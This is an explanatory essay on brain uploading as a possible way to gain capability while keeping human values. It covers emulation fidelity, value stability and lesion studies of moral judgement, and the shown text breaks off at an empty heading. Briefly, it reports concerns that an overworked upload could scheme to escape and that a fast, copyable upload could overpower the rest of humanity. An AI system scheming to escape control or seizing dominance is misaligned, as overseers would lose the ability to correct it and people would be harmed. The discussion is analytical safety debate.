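# Brain uploading as a way to enhance human ability while keeping human values

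## What is brain uploading, and why might it preserve human values?

Brain uploading is a proposed technology for copying a person's mind into a computer. Engineers would scan the person's brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model so that it thinks, remembers and chooses as the person does. The running model is called an upload, and researchers usually call the technique whole brain emulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a technical roadmap for it after a 2007 workshop at Oxford, and later work still uses their definitions.

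Nobody has uploaded a person, a mouse or even a worm. According to the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), the most advanced model of a whole organism is of *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. The model reproduces basic crawling, but it cannot learn and is not a copy of any individual worm.

People want uploads for many reasons, including longer life, better neuroscience and faster testing of medical treatments. Some AI safety researchers want them because an upload would start out with a person's values, and a computer might then give it abilities that no human has.

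### Neurons, synapses and the chemistry around them

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, connected by about 170 trillion synapses. A neuron is a cell that receives electrical signals, mostly through branching fibres called dendrites, and passes them on. When the voltage across its outer membrane crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief pulse called a spike down an output fibre to the synapses at the far end.

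A synapse is a junction between two neurons, usually with a tiny gap in it. A spike in the first neuron releases a chemical into the gap, and receptor proteins on the other side turn the chemical back into an electrical effect, which makes the second neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and these strengths change with experience. The conventional view is that most human learning is stored in these changes.

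A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them, but it leaves out a good deal. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how whole groups of neurons respond and learn. Many work through slow receptors, which set off a chain of chemical reactions instead of simply letting ions into or out of the cell as fast receptors do. Steven Byrnes (2023) points out in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* that these reactions can alter almost anything about the cell over almost any length of time, including its gene activity and the way its synapses change.

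In the dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a researcher who goes by davidad, and who wrote a plan for human uploads before 2040, lays out the usual case that an upload could ignore most of this. The argument is that people react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster. In that time a chemical can travel no farther than across a synapse, so everything else must be electrical. Voltage differences exist only across membranes, so all the information processing behind thought must depend on membranes and synapses.

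Davidad accepts that much but thinks people wrongly conclude from it that the shapes and connections of neurons are enough. Membranes contain at least dozens of importantly different proteins, and these govern how each cell behaves, so a scan would have to record them too. A reader of the dialogue raised a more basic objection, that most of what anyone cares about in a mind takes minutes rather than seconds, and slow thinking may rely on slow chemistry. That worry seems fair for values in particular, because people rarely settle hard moral questions quickly.

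### From a brain to a running program

Uploading has three steps: scan the brain, supply the rules by which its parts work, and run the result.

Present scanning methods destroy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and photograph the sections under an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes.

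The scan records the state of one brain at one moment, much as a file of weights records the state of an artificial neural network. Running an emulation also requires rules for how that state changes. Forward dynamics determine how neurons respond to their inputs over milliseconds to seconds, while update rules determine how neurons and synapses change over minutes to years. A model with only forward dynamics, called a frozen emulation, can react but cannot learn or form lasting memories. To find the rules, researchers record and stimulate living neurons, then fit equations to the responses. This work is far from complete, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that most models still leave out neuromodulators.

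In the last step, a computer calculates each neuron's next state from its current state and inputs, thousands of times for every second of the upload's life. The model also needs at least a rough body and some surroundings, since a brain without senses or muscles has nothing to respond to and no way to act. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that modeling the brain and some parts of the body is enough.

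### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation from emulation, though many people use the words interchangeably. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a program that emulates an old computer copies what the processor and memory do but ignores the electronics underneath.

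They also define simulation and emulation formally. The original system has a state *x*(*t*) that changes by the rule *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), where *I* is the input, and its output is *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). The model likewise has a state *X*(*t*), a rule of change *F* and an output rule *G*. The model simulates the original if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if *F* is also the same rule as *f* under a one-to-one matching between the model's states and the original's. This extra condition excludes a model in which *G* produces the right outputs but the internal state changes in a quite different way.

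Taken strictly, the definition is probably too demanding for any brain emulation to meet. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that the smallest initial error grows until the copy behaves differently from the original. But brains are noisy anyway, and people remain themselves despite the noise. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise. An upload that met this standard would make choices the original might have made, though not always the same ones.

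Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. Ask it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, though, and it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to pin down the brain that wrote it. (The same doubt applies to any imitation model, meaning a machine-learning model that predicts what a person would say or do from records of that person.)

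The main attraction of emulation for preserving values is that it copies the brain's internal structure. If a model only matches how a person behaves in ordinary life, that is weak evidence of how it would behave in situations the person never faced, and a mind with many copies and great influence would face such situations constantly. One participant in the 2023 dialogue distinguishes human-like systems from "humanish" ones, which look and behave much the same but work differently. Copying the internal structure is a reason to expect a human-like system.

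### Copying a brain without understanding it

Neuroscientists cannot explain how a brain produces intelligence or kindness, but Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that emulating a brain may not require such an explanation. An emulation needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules that determine how those parts change from one moment to the next. One can know how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals without knowing why it is organised that way. For example, rhythmic firing across many neurons might be what binds a colour and a shape into one perceived object. If so, a correct model of the neurons would produce the rhythm even if its builders had never heard of the theory.

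Sandberg and Bostrom say the hypothesis has limits. Researchers need some theory to tell which data are relevant, and some grasp of high-level behaviour to test whether the model works. They must also understand the individual components well enough to model them, and have a computer big enough to run the model.

Above all, emulation requires the brain to have scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, the fine structure no longer affects large-scale behaviour. Lasers have this property, so a physicist can predict the beam without following every atom, but turbulent fluids lack it. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation would be infeasible if brains resembled turbulent fluids in this respect.

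The economist Robin Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes, thinks brains should be relatively easy to emulate. Evolution shaped the brain to process signals reliably, so the physical quantities that carry signals should be fairly well insulated from everything else in the cell. Artificial ears and eyes already rely on this.

Byrnes disagrees, and gives breastfeeding as one example. While an infant suckles, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses. Researchers knew exactly which behaviour they wanted to explain, and the cells were unusually easy to reach, but it still took decades to build a model in which the cells produced the pulses. This was partly because the neurons coordinate through chemicals that leak out of their dendrites, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. Someone who copied a brain without understanding it would face many such cases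 and wouldn't know what behaviour to look for.

The example is better evidence that this is hard than that it is impossible, since the researchers did eventually get their bottom-up model. The dispute also matters for safety, and Byrnes would prefer Hanson to be right. People could run and copy an upload that nobody understands, but they could hardly alter it without breaking it. If uploading requires a real understanding of the brain, that understanding would also let people build variants, such as one with ten times as many neurons in the cortex and a single drive to maximise a company's share price.

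### The argument from copying

The alignment problem is how to make powerful AI systems pursue what people actually want. Nobody can write human values out in full, because people hold some values they can't put into words and work out others only when a new case comes up. Developers also train modern systems until their behaviour scores well, rather than writing in their goals line by line. A system can score well even if it has learned a goal that differs from the intended one in situations the training didn't cover. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon likened the task to threading a needle.

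Uploading would copy a person without requiring anyone to describe what that person values.

1. A person's values reside in the brain, in its structure, chemistry and activity.
2. A close enough copy of that brain has the same values.
3. A computer can run the copy faster than the original, duplicate it and improve it.
4. So capability can grow without anyone having to specify human values.

Salamon described uploads as "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs. They have our values." She added that this has downsides, which she illustrated with a picture of marching soldiers. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes the research but grants that solving nearly all of the brain emulation problem would be great. It objects that a project is much more likely to stop partway, with some of the brain's capabilities in the computer and no finished upload.

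Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, offers what he calls an existence proof for alignment. In mathematics, an existence proof shows that something of a given kind exists, without necessarily giving a way to find it. Wyeth's example of a more intelligent agent aligned with a less intelligent one is a faster upload of a living person. He expects that he and his upload would want to protect the same family and friends, avert the same catastrophes and solve the same mathematical problems. He suspects that this is essentially the only example.

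Wyeth's claim has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that a typical upload cares at least a little about its original, so even an all-powerful upload would protect her and try to improve her life. The strong form is that near-perfect alignment is possible, with the upload acting on the wishes its original had before the scan. Wyeth is confident of the weak form and thinks the strong form holds approximately for some people but not for all. One difficulty is that many values refer to the person who holds them. For example, Wyeth wants to be solving mathematical problems himself for the next ten thousand years, and after an upload, he and his copy would each want this for himself.

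This is a loose proof. Much of the evidence is Wyeth's prediction of how he himself would behave. He also says alignment might fail if the original forced the upload to work constantly for no reward, because the upload could well scheme to escape. Finally, the example covers only a copy that thinks faster, not one that thinks better than its original could at any speed.

Few people in this debate dispute the premise that values reside in the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom judge that an emulation could pass for the person among acquaintances even if no strong metaphysical assumption is true. Whether the emulation would be conscious matters more for how people ought to treat it than for what it would choose. The practical question is which brain parts and processes carry a person's values, because a project might copy those badly and the rest well.

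The premise about copies depends on how close is "close enough" for a copy's values to count as preserved. It is also unclear whether a scan can record that much, whether anyone can supply the missing rules, and how anyone would check the result. The 2026 memo describes the risk that uploading would produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane".

Uploads could probably be sped up and copied, since they are software. Holden Karnofsky makes both points about "digital people" on his blog, Cold Takes. The size of the gain is much less certain. Salamon imagined uploads running a hundred or a thousand times faster than people, whereas the 2026 memo puts early ones at about five times at most. This premise needs an account of how uploads would amplify human decision-making in practice. Improving uploads is riskier than speeding them up or copying them, because it changes the mind that was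 supposed to carry the values. Salamon warned that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast".

The conclusion also requires that an upload's values survive further copying, speed and enhancement. The first two premises don't establish this, because they concern only the moment of copying, while the conclusion concerns everything that happens afterwards.

### Shared values, trust and service to humanity

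Discussions of uploading often conflate three claims: that an upload shares one person's values, that other people can trust it, and that it would serve humanity. The argument from copying supports only the first. Wyeth accepts this. He does not believe in "human values" as a single thing, and he advocates only aligning one agent with one person.

Trusting an upload requires more than knowing that the copy is accurate. A perfect upload of a liar would also be a liar, so people would need to know whom they had copied. The 2026 memo questions whether even a perfect copy of a decent person would stay trustworthy in circumstances so unlike any human life. It adds that developers can see much more of what goes on inside a language model than inside an upload, and will have put far more work into testing the model. But the 2023 dialogue includes the reply that human minds usually fail in human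 ways, and that people roughly know the signs. Both points seem right, since this familiarity helps most while the upload's life still resembles a human one.

The claim that an upload would serve humanity is stronger still. Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, argues that having human desires is very different from being aligned with other people's. By his standard, an aligned agent would have no self-interest and would want only what is best for those it serves, which even devoted parents don't manage. Ordinary selfishness is tolerable among people of roughly equal power, but an upload might become more powerful than everyone else. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* describes how a single upload, if it were both fast and copyable, could become a vast population of rapid thinkers that the rest of humanity could not keep up with.

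Wyeth's answer is to upload a fairly large number of people and let them enforce norms on one another, as people do now. The group would number more than ten once the technology has been well tested, and might eventually include everyone. But Dearnaley expects the upload who improves fastest to dominate everyone else, uploaded or not. He therefore argues for solving AI alignment before uploading people, the reverse of the usual plan, because only an aligned AI smarter than the uploads could keep them in check.

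## How close must a copy be before its values count as preserved?

The choice of whom to upload matters only if the upload keeps that person's values. No copy will be exact, so the argument from copying needs a standard for how much error is acceptable. The standards researchers have proposed for brain emulation in general are a reasonable place to start, though values play little part in them.

### The roadmap's ladder

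Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible achievements from a list of brain parts up to the survival of a particular person. They do not mention values in their criteria, so the right-hand column below is an inference from the other two.

| Level | What the builders have | What it implies about values |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size, with their properties and interactions | Nothing |
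| 1b. Complete scan | A detailed 3D scan of one brain | The values may be in the data, but nothing acts on them |
| 2. Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, ready for a model | The same |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness | Very little |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning | Human motives, but nobody's in particular |
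| 5. Individual emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, with most memories and skills | Probably many of the person's values, with no limit on the error |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | An upload that can fill a human role and, at best, fool people who know the original | The right choices in situations that acquaintances see |
| 6b. Mind emulation | The same kind of conscious experience | A separate question |
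| 6c. Personal identity emulation | The same person, or a surviving continuation | A separate question |

Level 5 is a weak standard for judging whether values are preserved, because it requires only that the upload be closer to the original brain than to anyone else's. An upload could meet it and still have lost the person's patience or sense of fairness. For an emulated animal, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise it. Recognition is also a weak test of values, since families still recognise a relative whose dementia has changed what he cares about.

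Level 6a is stricter, since the upload must answer so much like the original that her acquaintances can't tell the difference. But they have only seen her in ordinary settings, such as work and dinner, so they can't judge whether the upload would behave as she would when running a government or arguing with a thousand copies of herself.

The ladder ranks results but doesn't specify how much biological detail is needed to produce them. At the 2007 workshop, most participants guessed that the detail needed was somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside each cell. One of them, John Fiala, thought a spiking network was the minimum that could capture an individual.

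### The 2025 scales and the "minimal brain emulation"

Zanichelli and colleagues use several separate scales, so a model can do well on one and badly on another. Three of the scales for outward behaviour bear on values. The first, personality, runs from no traits, through basic and scattered ones, to a complete profile that emerges from the neural activity. The second measures how far the model's behaviour extends beyond the kinds of situation its builders had data on. The third, the learning horizon, is how long the model can go on learning, from not at all, through seconds and days, to years. A frozen emulation might have a complete personality but be unable to learn.

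Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) also grade a model's internals, including its wiring, cell types, neuromodulators and capacity for synaptic change. They use these to define a "minimal brain emulation", the least that should count as an emulation. The web version of their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists five requirements. The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish diverse cell types, represent each neuron as at least a single point with a voltage, and run on the timescale of spikes.

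That list of minimum requirements includes neither neuromodulators nor lasting synaptic change. A model could therefore qualify with no dopamine and no ability to learn, and such a model would be unlikely to have any particular person's values. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the minimum as necessary but not sufficient, measure faithfulness separately, and leave the preservation of personality out of their report.

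Their definition of "whole brain" also allows some neurons to be missing. The report requires 90% of them and the web version 95%. In a human brain, the missing tenth would be more than eight billion neurons, and it could include all of a small structure with a large role in motivation.

### Error, chaos and noise

Brains are probably chaotic, so we shouldn't expect an upload to predict what its original will do next week. The copy's error would grow roughly as *δ*(*t*) = *δ*₀*e*^(*λt*), where *δ*₀ is the initial error and *λ* is its growth rate. Better scanning would hardly delay the divergence. If the error doubled every tenth of a second, a scan a thousand times more accurate would keep the copy matching the original for only one more second, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

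Sandberg and Bostrom's softer test, that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise, avoids this problem, but for values it must also require that the errors have no consistent direction. Noise that is independent from neuron to neuron averages out, so the average over 10,000 neurons is a hundred times less noisy than a single neuron, whereas an error that is the same in every neuron remains at full size. If a model made a whole population of neurons 1% too sensitive to dopamine, each neuron could be well within its normal noise while the population was reliably wrong, and the upload's choices might all be biased in the same direction.

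Shores (2011) raises a different objection in *Misbehaving Machines*, that brain noise may be too erratic for the test to mean much. Shores cites evidence that this noise follows a 1/*f* pattern, which Shores takes to mean that extreme events are far more common than a bell curve predicts and that one anomaly can have effects long afterwards. Even a perfect copy could then become very different from its original. This is a good reason not to expect the two to stay alike, but a weaker reason to think the copy would lose the person's values, because the same noise acts on everyone and most people's values don't change drastically.

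Their individual moral choices are less steady. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which causing one death would save five lives, then gave them the same dilemmas about a week later. On the average dilemma, 49% of people changed their rating on a seven-point scale, and 14% switched sides. Few of these changes seem to have come from careful thought. In a third round, people who had shifted before were more likely to shift again, and those who reported rethinking a dilemma accounted for only about a sixth of the shifts. Some of the instability may be measurement error, since people may not take an online dilemma as seriously as a real one.

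By this measure, an upload that disagreed with its original on one in seven such dilemmas would match the original's answers as well as the original person does a week later. This would not hold if the upload's disagreements all leaned the same way, for example towards sacrificing the one person.

### Present choices, new situations and later change

"Keeping a person's values" can mean three things, which are easier to distinguish with some notation. Let *P*(*a* | *s*, *h*) be the probability that the person would choose action *a* in situation *s*, after a series of experiences *h* since the scan. Let *Q*(*a* | *s*, *h*) be the same probability for the upload.

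- The upload matches the person's present choices if *Q* is close to *P* in familiar situations, before any new experiences.
- It matches her choices in new situations if *Q* is also close to *P* when *s* is unlike anything she has faced.
- It matches how her values would change if *Q* stays close to *P* whatever experiences *h* contains, including years of learning and reflection.

A good simulation could match a person's present choices, as the model trained on a diary might. Copying the brain's internal structure should help in new situations. Matching how the person would later change also requires accurate update rules, so a frozen emulation can't do it.

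A frozen emulation may be safer for a short task, because its values can't drift. But people don't treat their present values as final. If someone would have given up a prejudice after hearing a good argument, an upload that can't learn keeps the prejudice. Values also change in regular ways as people age. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) analysed 11 years of surveys covering 10,860 people. They found that values changed faster in younger adults, and that universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, became relatively more important with age. The values of a faithful upload of a thirty-year-old should probably change more over a decade than those of a sixty-year-old's upload.

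An upload that changes exactly as the original person would have changed could still change in ways she would not want. If power would have corrupted her, it would corrupt a perfect upload in the same way, and the upload's values would drift even though the copy had no flaw.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define fidelity as the match between a person's scores and the upload's across many tests. Low scores should be reproduced too, so the upload of a person with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. They add that becoming an upload could shift someone's personality, desires and goals. In the notation above, waking up as software is part of *h*, and the shift is faithful if the original person would have reacted the same way. But the original can never have that experience, so there is no original reaction to compare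 with the upload's.

The required accuracy of a copy therefore depends on what the upload will do. An upload that advises on familiar problems for an hour can be much less accurate than one that will govern for a century.

### A year of ordinary change as a yardstick

One natural standard is the amount of change that people accept in themselves. If an upload differs from the original person by less than she will change in a year, it seems odd to say that her values are lost.

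There are no uploads to measure, so this illustration uses repeated tests of living people. Smallenbroek and Stanciu summarise earlier studies in which people filled in a values questionnaire twice. The correlation between the two sets of answers averaged 0.75 after six weeks and 0.56 after one to two years. If the scores have the same average and spread both times, the typical gap between a person's two scores is √(2(1 − *r*)) standard deviations, where *r* is the correlation. The gap is therefore 0.71 standard deviations after six weeks and 0.94 after one to two years. For two strangers, whose scores have a correlation of zero, it would be 1.41.

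Suppose a project uploads several hundred people, gives each upload the questionnaire the next day, and finds a typical gap of 0.8 standard deviations between upload and person. Much of this gap would come from the ordinary inconsistency of people filling in questionnaires. If the whole six-week gap is such inconsistency, one can remove it by subtracting its square from the square of each measured gap and taking the square root. Copying would then have moved people's values by about 0.4 standard deviations, less than the roughly 0.6 that a year of life moves them, so the uploads would pass by this measure.

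The yardstick is too generous in at least two ways. First, it averages over all values, including ones that don't matter to people. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found that the values people ranked highest tended to be the most stable. An upload could therefore pass on average despite losing a value the original person would never have given up.

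The other, more serious weakness is that correlations can't detect a shift that everyone shares. If every upload cared less about other people than its original did, by the same amount, the correlation could still be perfect. A flaw in the emulation software would change every upload in the same way, whereas a year of ordinary life changes different people in different ways. Anyone using this measure should also compare the averages, and set a much stricter limit on any change the uploads share.

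### The objection that minds are not computations

All these standards assume that a brain follows some rule that a computer could also follow. Johannes Jaeger, in *The Cyborg Myth* (2026), argues that it doesn't. He criticizes a thought experiment in which someone's neurons are replaced, one at a time, with devices that do the same job, until the whole brain is a machine. Jaeger says this works for the planks of a ship because a plank has a fixed job, but what a neuron does depends on its history, its neighbours and the chemicals around it, and nobody could list in advance everything it might do.

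Jaeger traces this to the way cells maintain themselves. Proteins must fold correctly to work, folding needs the right chemical conditions inside the cell, and proteins in the cell's membrane maintain those conditions. Each process depends on the others, and the cell keeps regenerating its own rules, whereas a computer's hardware and basic rules come from outside. Following the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, Jaeger concludes that a living system has no well-defined set of possible states. If so, the formal definition of emulation, which presupposes such a set, can't apply to a brain.

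The usual reply comes from functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines an upload with one computational element for each neuron, and for any other part of the brain that matters, each duplicating exactly how the original responds to its inputs. If the replacement happens gradually, each new element interacts with its neighbours just as the original did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Chalmers also argues that consciousness would survive, but the claim about behaviour is the important one for values. He assumes that claim, and acknowledges that such a duplicate is possible only if the brain's components are computable.

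Jaeger is right that the thought experiment can't show that an adequate replacement neuron is possible, but his own argument doesn't rule one out. He accepts that cells obey physics and chemistry and that people can simulate their behaviour, and he claims only that no simulation captures every possible future. But an upload only has to match the person's choices as closely as her own choices match from one occasion to the next, and the behaviour that nobody can list in advance may have little to do with whether she is kind. His objection is strongest if the upload must also change over time as she would have, because over many years cells rebuild themselves in ways that a model with fixed rules might miss.

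A milder form of the objection is that a mind needs a body, because hunger, tiredness and hormones shape what people want. Builders can treat the body as a source of inputs or model it as part of the system. This could make uploading much more expensive, but it is no reason to think that values can't be copied.

### Consciousness and personal identity

Chalmers separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the same person, which people often confuse. He imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has all his qualities, and so presumably his values, but anyone who killed Chalmers would still have killed him. He leans towards thinking that people could survive an upload that destroys the brain, though he would hesitate before trying it. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that a mind could be uploaded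 only if it were an abstract thing, like the text of a book, and that this conflicts with the leading theories of personal identity. Even if Goldwater is right and the original person dies during the scan, the upload might still vote, give advice and keep promises as that person would have.

Consciousness is harder to set aside. Some philosophers hold that only biological systems can be conscious, and an unconscious upload arguably has no values, only a tendency to act as if it had them. The argument from copying depends only on that tendency. Conscious feeling may well affect what people choose, as compassion seems to. If so, an upload without it would either choose differently, which is a failure of fidelity that tests might catch, or have some other process that affects its choices in the same way.

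Identity matters for values that concern oneself. Chalmers describes a man called Dave whose brain survives the scan, leaving both the original, BioDave, and an upload, DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's possessions and friends. A DigiDave who believes he is Dave will want them too, but an otherwise identical DigiDave who believes he is a copy may not.

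## Which brain parts and processes carry a person's values?

If researchers can't copy every part of a brain equally well, they need to know which errors would change the upload's values. A person's values depend on several brain systems. Roughly, circuits deep in the brain produce drives and emotions, dopamine and similar chemicals change what a person learns to want, and circuits at the front of the cortex compare options.

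### How a brain comes to value things

Tiredness, hunger and the wish for company all affect a person's decision whether to spend Saturday helping a friend move house. These depend heavily on subcortical structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The best evidence about particular drives comes from animals. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone's essay in the magazine Asterisk, describes a circuit that Catherine Dulac's laboratory found in the mouse hypothalamus. The circuit makes isolation unpleasant and leads mice to socialise more when they meet other mice again.

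Dopamine matters for learning as well as for mood. Some dopamine neurons respond to the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, which researchers call the prediction error. In the simplest model, each experience changes an option's expected value *V* by the rule

*V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*),

where *r* is the reward received and *α* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the helper expected a reward of 2 and her friend's gratitude was worth 10 to her, a learning rate of 0.25 would raise the expected value of helping from 2 to 4. Once she expects the gratitude, the value stops changing. An upload with faulty dopamine signals could therefore start with the right values and then learn the wrong ones.

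The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the front of the brain near the midline, is the region researchers most often link to weighing options. Its neurons respond to the emotional value of what a person perceives, and its fibres reach the brainstem regions that produce the bodily responses of emotion, such as sweating. Brain imaging suggests that its activity also tracks how much a reward is worth to someone. But imaging can't show whether a region is necessary for a choice or merely active during it, so researchers study people who have lost the region to find out.

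### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

In *3. Two subsystems*, part of a series on brain-like AI that he last revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a part learns from scratch. The parts that do, which he calls the learning subsystem, make up more than 90% of the brain by volume and include the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Their outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Genes specify most of its circuits, which run reflexes and send the learning subsystem its rewards. On this view, a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex use broadly similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the person's brainstem rewards things like social status.

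This raises a puzzle, because most human values involve concepts that no innate circuit could contain. Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, yet his hypothalamus has no representation of "scientist" or "admire".

Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. For example, he thinks an innate circuit triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is basically safe, as when someone tickles a baby. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict when the laughter circuit is about to fire. Learning preserves the connections that improve the prediction and weakens the others. Years later, the same predictor responds to a joke, which involves no physical danger, and triggers laughter. Byrnes suspects that the brain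 has hundreds or thousands of these predictors, mostly in and around the striatum.

If Byrnes is right, a person's values depend on both subsystems. Her attachment to a particular friend or cause is in learned connections, but whether attachment feels rewarding at all depends on innate circuits. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can learn languages, plan well and correctly answer questions about what is honourable, but aren't motivated by it. He thinks this is because they lack some of the usual social instincts.

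Some evidence from animals supports the theory. Young songbirds learn to sing by copying an older bird, and their dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the song the bird remembers. So a reward signal can depend on a learned memory, as the theory requires. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the fly's main learning centre. But Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, says the details are far from validated, and nobody has traced a human moral concern from an innate circuit through a Thought Assessor to a choice.

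### Moral judgement after prefrontal damage

The human evidence is better for the vmPFC. Early case studies, which Schneider and Koenigs (2017) review, describe people who became emotionally flat, made poor decisions and behaved inappropriately after damage to this area.

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) compared six adults who had vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain with 12 people who had brain damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. The six had IQs from 84 to 143, and patients of this kind usually still know social and moral rules. But a clinician rated empathy, embarrassment and guilt as severely impaired in five of the six and mildly to moderately impaired in the other.

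Everyone read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would take some action. The groups did not differ on the 18 scenarios with no moral content or on the 11 moral ones with little emotional force. The other 21 involved harming someone directly, for example by pushing a person off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar from hitting five others. Eight of these were easy choices, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and every patient refused.

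The groups differed on the 13 hard cases, such as smothering one's own baby to save a number of people. The patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of people with damage elsewhere. At the first ratio, if healthy people approved an act 30% of the time, the patients would approve it about 67% of the time. Healthy people change their minds about dilemmas too, but the patients approved more often in all 13 cases. An upload's builders should fear this kind of consistent error most.

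Six patients is a small group, but *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites several later studies that found the same basic result. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* adds that these patients decide faster than other people and sweat less as they decide. They also judge actions mainly by their results, so they misjudge accidents and failed attempts to hurt someone.

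The meaning of this result is less clear. Koenigs and colleagues think the patients feel too little aversion to harming others and fall back on the rule of saving the most lives. But the same kind of patient rejects unfair offers more often than other people do in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Someone whose emotions were simply dull should take the money. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage weakens social emotions but also makes people quick to anger when provoked. In *Response to Greene*, Moll and de Oliveira-Souza (2007) argue that the damage affects some moral feelings and spares others, rather than blunting emotion in general.

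The dilemmas are part of the problem. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that players in the ultimatum game win or lose real money, whereas nobody acts on an answer about a runaway boxcar. *Beyond Trolleyology* adds that such dilemmas don't separate three things: how much people care about consequences, how much they care about moral rules, and how ready they are to act at all. "More utilitarian" may therefore be the wrong description of what changed.

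A newer experiment avoids hypothetical questions. Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, studied 28 people with vmPFC damage, 21 with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. In each trial, participants chose between two symbols, one of which won points 75% of the time and the other 25%. Depending on the block of trials, the points became money for the participant, money for a stranger, or nothing.

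When the stranger benefited, the vmPFC patients picked the better symbol only 57% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. They did worse for the stranger than when nobody benefited, a pattern neither comparison group showed. They also lost the usual advantage in learning for themselves over learning for no one, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. Yet their scores on a self-report empathy questionnaire and a short cognitive test matched those of healthy people, so those two tests would miss a similar change in an upload.

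The average patient had lost 2.74 cubic centimetres of tissue, or about 0.2% of a typical brain. The location of the damage predicted how well patients learned, but its total size did not. Damage to two parts of the anterior cingulate cortex was particularly bad for learning to help others.

Hard moral choices seem to depend on a balance between several brain regions, and an error in copying any of them could upset it. Copying the vmPFC well would therefore not be enough to preserve a person's values. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that people with damage to both hippocampi, which are better known for their role in memory, were less willing than others to harm one person to save several. Big Think describes a similar result from van Honk and colleagues, who compared five people with damage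 to part of the amygdala with 11 people without brain damage.

The effect of vmPFC damage also depends on the age at which it occurs. Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues found that people whose vmPFC was damaged while they were growing up made more self-interested moral judgements. People whose vmPFC is damaged in adulthood mostly don't. In a University of Iowa summary, Asp suggests that once people have learned the basic rules against harming others for their own benefit, vmPFC damage no longer removes them. This is mildly encouraging for uploads, since the person being scanned is an adult who has already learned these rules.

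### Drugs and disease

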